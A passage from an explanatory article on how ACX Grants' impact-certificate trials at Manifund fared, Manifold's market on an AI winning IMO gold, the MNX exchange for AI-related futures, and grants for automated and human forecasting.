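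A median stops one eccentric judge from setting the price. It also means that a project only one judge believes in gets almost nothing, however strong that belief, whereas venture investors make much of their money on companies that most of their rivals turned down. A more serious problem was that the judges still had to predict results, although the market was supposed to make that unnecessary. Mehta hadn't finished, and their instructions told them to consider what his progress suggested about later results. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

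Chen also had conflicts of interest. He had invested in Manifolio, judged it, helped pay for the buybacks, and part-owned the site it served. Alexander decided not to worry about this because the market was a test and Chen was giving away more than he stood to gain. Using the median limited Chen's influence as a judge, but Manifolio must have been the other project whose price he and Alexander raised, so he helped decide that his own investment would be profitable. Although the sums were small here, a larger market would need a rule against judges evaluating their own investments.

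Several readers blamed the trial's design. One argued that if investors were only guessing what Alexander and his friends would like, the judges could just publish their first impressions at the start. A warning that the judges saw no point in more Polymarket subsidies would have saved $8,000. Alexander answered that commenting on 500 applications would take longer than judging them the usual way, and that a real impact market would have many buyers with different tastes. His answer works for a large market, but the trial had only one buyer.

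Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Founders got funded, nobody found a ruinous loophole, and no one had complained of being cheated. But he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, and the investors' whole purpose was to satisfy the final buyer. Chen gave the trial 6.

In his judging notes, Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that Alexander had done better, at least for the typical grantee, when he picked the first ACX grantees himself. He named two confounders. The earlier round offered much more money, which may have attracted more serious applicants, and bigger grants also pay for more time to work. Chen was one of those first grantees. The contrast is less obvious among the 2021 forecasting grants alone, since one produced Manifold but two of the other three soon stalled.

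Chen wrote in his notes that much of the work of judging projects afterwards was checking whether people had delivered what they promised. He thought his valuations could be wrong by a factor of two, and he noticed that he was being influenced by how much a project had cost. He had also misjudged two of his three favourites when they applied, dismissing Manifolio as too geeky and the Base Rate Times as something like a scam. Those early misjudgments support the case for paying afterwards, even if the investors were no better at picking successful projects.

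### What Manifund did next

Manifund had nothing to do for six months while the founders worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that it take up regranting, in which a donor gives each of several experts a budget to grant as they see fit. Regranting became a much bigger business for Manifund than certificates. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts $5.1 million across 331 grants. Abramovitch became a regrantor, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists him among three who gave early funding to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. A single regrantor can fund a project, whereas Mehta had needed the support of three out of five judges.

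Manifund kept experimenting with certificates on a small scale. From November 2023 it ran a fund, with monthly valuations, for projects that served Manifold's users. The fund paid out $16,000. The best projects had attracted no investors, so Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked as well. An essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk drew no investors either.

The largest test came with the 2024 round of ACX Grants. Alexander turned down 317 of 351 proposals, and Astral Codex Ten then invited the rejected applicants to sell certificates instead. About 140 were interested and eligible, and 44 were on the site when it opened. Five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the next round of ACX Grants, agreed to consider buying certificates from successful projects.

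This time anyone could invest, but they could only pass their winnings on to other charities. This rule avoided the accreditation requirement and made the purchases tax-deductible. It also addressed a reader's 2023 objection that a donor on a 50% tax rate would do better with an ordinary gift. However, it removed the chance of personal profit, which had been the investors' reason to choose carefully.

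Twelve projects reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000. They included a plan to present news through prediction markets and another to adapt a hybrid car to chip wood and generate electricity, according to Manifold's market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

Investors were still scarce. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each of them $500 of a donor's money to invest. One volunteer, whose comments had impressed the donor, got an extra $5,000. Together they allocated about $17,000, perhaps a third of the total investment. Most of the volunteers enjoyed it, and founders liked their comments, but some volunteers found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing. The market was also at a disadvantage because Alexander had already taken the proposals he thought best.

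The five funders were supposed to decide on their purchases in 2025, but neither Manifund nor Alexander appears to have published the results. Some rejected projects did find money through the 2024 market, but it remains unclear whether investors picked the right ones. By spring 2024, Manifund said it was less excited about certificates and had yet to find a case where they "led to better funding decisions".

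Chen proposed a session on impact markets at a 2026 conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. He still considers them the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but admits that the plan to prove their worth through small tests "didn't pan out". With a few thousand dollars at stake, valuing and trading certificates takes more effort than it is worth. He now suggests that many charitable founders should set up companies instead, so that early backers can buy ordinary shares and large funders can pay the company for good work. Manifund plans to demonstrate impact markets with pretend money, though Chen said in the comments on *What happened to impact markets* that its immediate plans were not "full steam ahead".

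## What the grantees contributed to forecasting about AI

People were betting on AI within weeks of Manifold's opening. One early question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading math contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025.

### The Olympiad market

The question came from a November 2021 debate about the pace of AI progress between Paul Christiano, whose ideas later inspired Manifund's impact market, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. The Olympiad was one of the few concrete things they disagreed about. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in any contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8% for Christiano and 16% or more for Yudkowsky.

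They bet credibility instead of money. Christiano measured the winner's credit in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities they had given to whatever happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Austin Chen then opened a market so others could bet too. By July 2025, Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had about 2,900 traders and 5 million mana in trades.

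| Date | Price of Yes | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet on No |
| July 2024 | Up 20 points, then 30 | A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level |
| Early 2025 | About 85% | Traders were discussing OpenAI's new reasoning models |
| May 2025 | 82% | Traders were arguing about whether AI could solve combinatorics problems |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | The results were a week away |
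| 19 July 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-medal score |

The trader who pushed the price down in 2022 thought No was "a steal" but complained that the bet would tie up their mana for years. To someone who put the chance of gold at 12%, halfway between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's figures, a No share bought for 0.60 mana would be worth 0.88, an expected gain of 47%. Over three and a half years, that is about 12% a year, and a good trader could hope to do better on a series of short-term questions. Manifold's team suggested several remedies, including small interest-free loans and a fee on idle balances. The market resolved Yes, so anyone who held No to the end lost their whole stake.

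### What counts as a gold medal?

The title gave a deadline of the end of 2025, but the bet required an AI built before the contest. Solutions appear online within a day or so of the contest, so a model released that autumn might have had access to them. In early 2025 two traders argued over whether OpenAI's o3-mini could settle the question by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano said in the Manifold discussion that he would count only the 2025 contest.

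The market would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. One trader on Manifold objected that this left the outcome to "two random people" and favoured Yes, because only one of them had to be persuaded. Needing only one of them does make Yes more likely. If each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a doubtful result, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Manifold had already cancelled the sweepcash version of the market in December 2024. When a trader asked why, someone replied that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstake.

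By June 2025 Christiano had written a much fuller account of how he would judge the bet:

- The developers had to choose their software, settings and computers before the contest, and could not adjust them after seeing the problems.
- The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, like a human contestant.
- It could work in ordinary language or in a formal proof language, but whoever translated the problems could not make them easier.
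- It could write many candidate proofs, but it had to pick one itself. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- Only fully correct answers counted, and there had to be enough of them for gold.

If nobody could tell how a jury would mark the answers, he would resolve the bet to his own probability that they deserved gold. He admitted it was still unclear whether a late attempt would count, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would not find it crazy if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt.

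On 19 July OpenAI announced a score of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the contest's graders had certified it. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved Yes. The result earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned against comparing such results too simply. He pointed out that students would also do far better with extra time, rewritten questions or a team leader who submitted only the best of six answers. Christiano's rules had ruled out most of this in advance, but they did let failures go unreported, which was also on Tao's list. Any number of companies could try, and only one had to succeed.

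### How good was the forecast?

On this one question, the early 2022 price of 40% has a better Brier score (0.36) than Yudkowsky's 16% (0.71) or Christiano's 8% (0.85). This is weak evidence for the crowd, because a few traders set the early price and they had little reason to correct it. The price a week before the results scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The May price of 82% would have scored 0.03, so two more months of news and argument made the forecast worse.

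A correct forecast of the medal would also have been less informative than it seemed in 2022. Christiano had expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. The sixth was much harder, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and had said that a gold without it would change his mind less.

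Still, a commercial exchange probably would not have listed this question in early 2022, when the answer was more than three years away and depended on the word of two bloggers. Chen could list it as soon as he read the post. The site also let Christiano explain what he meant when traders found gaps in the wording.

Questions about the same contest on other platforms produced different forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened almost a year before Chen's market and required the winning system to be open source. In March 2025, its 284 forecasters gave a median date of 2026, with half of the probability between 2025 and 2028. A Polymarket contract depended on two official AI-mathematics prizes, and its Yes shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent.

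A user on Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a version of the question with tighter rules, noticed that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another user suggested that the real-money markets probably required an open-source AI. If so, the 40-point gap is not evidence that either group of traders forecast better.

Definitions cause more trouble with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three recent forecasts and asks how anyone could grade them:

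| Forecaster | What they predict | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the human coders at an AI company | 2028 |
| LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters | AI that outdoes top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

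Some of the 23 years between the first and last dates must be real disagreement, but nobody can tell how much without a definition from Benaich. Benaich does have a strict rule for grading predictions with several conditions, which is to check all of them and not just the easiest. The Olympiad market's standard was roughly the opposite, since either man's word was enough.

### Manifold's plan to lead in AI forecasting

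When Manifold gave up sweepcash in March 2025, it told investors that it would become "the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion". It chose this focus because, it said, a significant fraction of its active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firm Jane Street. It decided to look for more people like them rather than a wider public. It had also just added numeric markets, which suit questions about benchmark scores or dates better than yes-or-no markets do.

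People who build AI systems should know things that other forecasters don't, but they also talk to one another and may share the same mistakes. When leading language models scored under 5% on a difficult American mathematics contest in spring 2025, a trader on the Olympiad market said the result should substantially change the views of "the AI hypersphere", which in their view included much of Manifold. Four months later, the group the trader had criticized turned out to be right. Still, Manifold's users mostly come from technology and finance, so few of them would bet against a belief common in both fields.

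### MNX, an exchange for the AI economy

Stephen Grugett took the idea further outside Manifold by founding MNX, a platform for trading AI-related assets for real money, with his Manifold colleague Ian Philips in autumn 2025. According to *MNX*, an index page for the Astral Codex Ten archive, he funded it himself at first and had a team of one or two people. MNX launched in February 2026, while Manifold users were betting on Manifold's next change of direction. The market's author ruled that the launch didn't count because MNX was a separate platform.

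Alexander again helped with publicity. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* announced MNX at Grugett's request in March, and *Open Thread 430* later carried an advertisement for a trader to run MNX's market-making pool. In June DigitalToday reported that MNX had raised $6.4 million from investors led by Village Global. The deal valued MNX at $40 million, almost twice the last valuation that Alexander reported for Manifold.

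MNX planned to offer futures on the valuations of AI start-ups, perpetual futures on computing power and on the shares of listed AI-related companies, and prediction markets about AI. A perpetual future has no end date. Buyers and sellers make regular payments to each other, called funding, which keep its price close to that of the underlying asset. MNX collects orders for 200 milliseconds and fills them together at one price, so traders gain nothing from being a few milliseconds faster.

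The start-up futures opened on 13 October 2026 and covered OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. They expire at the end of 2027. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) quotes Grugett's reasons for a fixed expiry date, which are that shares in private companies rarely change hands and that a perpetual contract tied to an old price is easy to manipulate and can charge its holders high funding payments. Traders can take positions worth up to three times their funds.

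If a company is still private at expiry, MNX will use public valuations from funding rounds, investment funds or private share sales. As a last resort, it can set the price itself under a published review process. That last option brings back the main risk in the founders' first plan for Manifold.

MNX runs on MegaETH, a network built on top of Ethereum, and had no US customers as of October. Grugett says it will seek the licences it needs to enter the United States. An exchange that serves Americans before registering risks a penalty like the one Polymarket received in 2022.

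MNX does not appear to have published its trading volume. On 18 November 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 20% chance that the volume would reach $100 million that year. By comparison, Kalshi handled more than $20 billion on a single football tournament.

Manifold now hosts play-money copies of several MNX contracts, with links to the real ones. One of these copies, *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, showed a price of $1,739 billion on the same day and had 104 traders. One trader had read the settlement rules and saw no reason for so high a price, and another attributed it to people betting foolishly. The copy takes its reference price from MNX, so its traders add little independent information about what Anthropic is worth.

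One critic of the launch argued that an anonymous market can't protect ordinary traders from insiders, who can always bet through friends or relatives. Anonymity also hides the most useful information, because nobody can tell which trades come from insiders. This objection matters more for MNX than for most exchanges because its founders spent years building a site popular with employees of the companies whose valuations MNX now lists.

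### Automated forecasting and its traps

Simon Chen, a different person from Manifold's Chen, received $25,000 in 2025 to make language models better forecasters. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that some models were already good at this and that Simon Chen wanted to do the "unfun" work of tuning them. A forecast depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. In Simon Chen's plan, these choices "form coalitions" based on their past performance.

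Alexander doesn't give the formula, but a simple weighted average shows the idea. If one setup forecasts 80% and another forecasts 60%, and the first has earned three times the weight, the combined forecast is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%.

Past success may be luck. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 setups that all guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting every answer right, so there is a 62% chance that at least one does, even though it would do no better than chance on new questions. Using more questions reduces the problem, as does testing the best setup on questions that weren't used to choose it.

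Another problem with past questions, which the Olympiad traders had already run into, is that a model may have learned the answers during training. A paper that Nuño Sempere highlighted in *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* calls this temporal leakage, and adds that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real forecasting. Questions about the future avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet.

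Simon Chen hoped to win money in forecasting tournaments once he had a prototype, and the tournaments would also be a fair test of it. He does not appear to have published any results.

### Sentinel's watch for disasters

Sempere's later project, Sentinel, relies on a team of human superforecasters to look for early signs of pandemics, wars and other disasters. It received $50,000 in 2025. The team publishes a weekly roundup of global risks and discusses what people could do before or after a disaster strikes. Its model for responding to disasters is VaccinateCA, a small group of Californians who noticed during the Covid pandemic that the state's vaccine policy was disorganised and built a website to help people find spare doses.

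The roundups cover AI alongside other subjects. One issue in spring 2025 covered the release of Anthropic's Claude 4, nuclear talks with Iran, and trade tensions, and an earlier one covered the dispute over whether OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the company. Reading so widely should help the team notice dangers that specialists would miss, but it leaves only a small part of the team's attention for each subject.

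Sempere said in mid-2025 that Sentinel's bottleneck was distribution, and asked readers to share its work. This weakness is more serious for a warning service than for an ordinary newsletter, because a warning has to reach someone who can act on it. He had also launched a service that let anyone ask an expert forecaster a question for $20 to $1,000.

### Where the forecasting money went

Sentinel pays a team to forecast, which is unusual among the grants. In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's much larger forecasting budget, one critic said that the money had gone overwhelmingly to community sites such as Manifold and Metaculus. He had seen none of it go to anything like paying three teams of three forecasters to compete on questions about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

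Open Philanthropy replied that this was "directionally true" but overstated. It had never funded Manifold. One of its largest forecasting grants had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute, which is not a platform. Metaculus also employed professional forecasters and ran tournaments for outside funders. Open Philanthropy expected to make more grants for narrower projects, and said that informing its own decisions had always been part of the purpose.

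The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, the panel whose median forecast for AGI is 2050, and LEAP is close to what the critic wanted. The complaint applies more to ACX Grants, because it gave half of its 2021 forecasting money to Manifold and Alexander had sent that round's AI applications to another funder.

In 2025 Alexander gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team writes scenarios about AGI and explains them to EU policy-makers. He is a member of the AI Futures Project and was encouraged by the American reception of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. The grant includes money for a dashboard of numbers to accompany the presentations, but its main purpose is to raise awareness.

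There appears to be no documented case of a government, AI company or funder changing a decision because of a grantee's forecast about AI. The clearest link between forecasts and decisions comes from outside AI. By spring 2026, Devansh Mehta, whose impact market for journalism had split the judges in 2023, was promoting an Ethereum Foundation contest to predict the value of open-source software projects. Forecasters competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the foundation planned to use the results to divide $350,000 among the projects.
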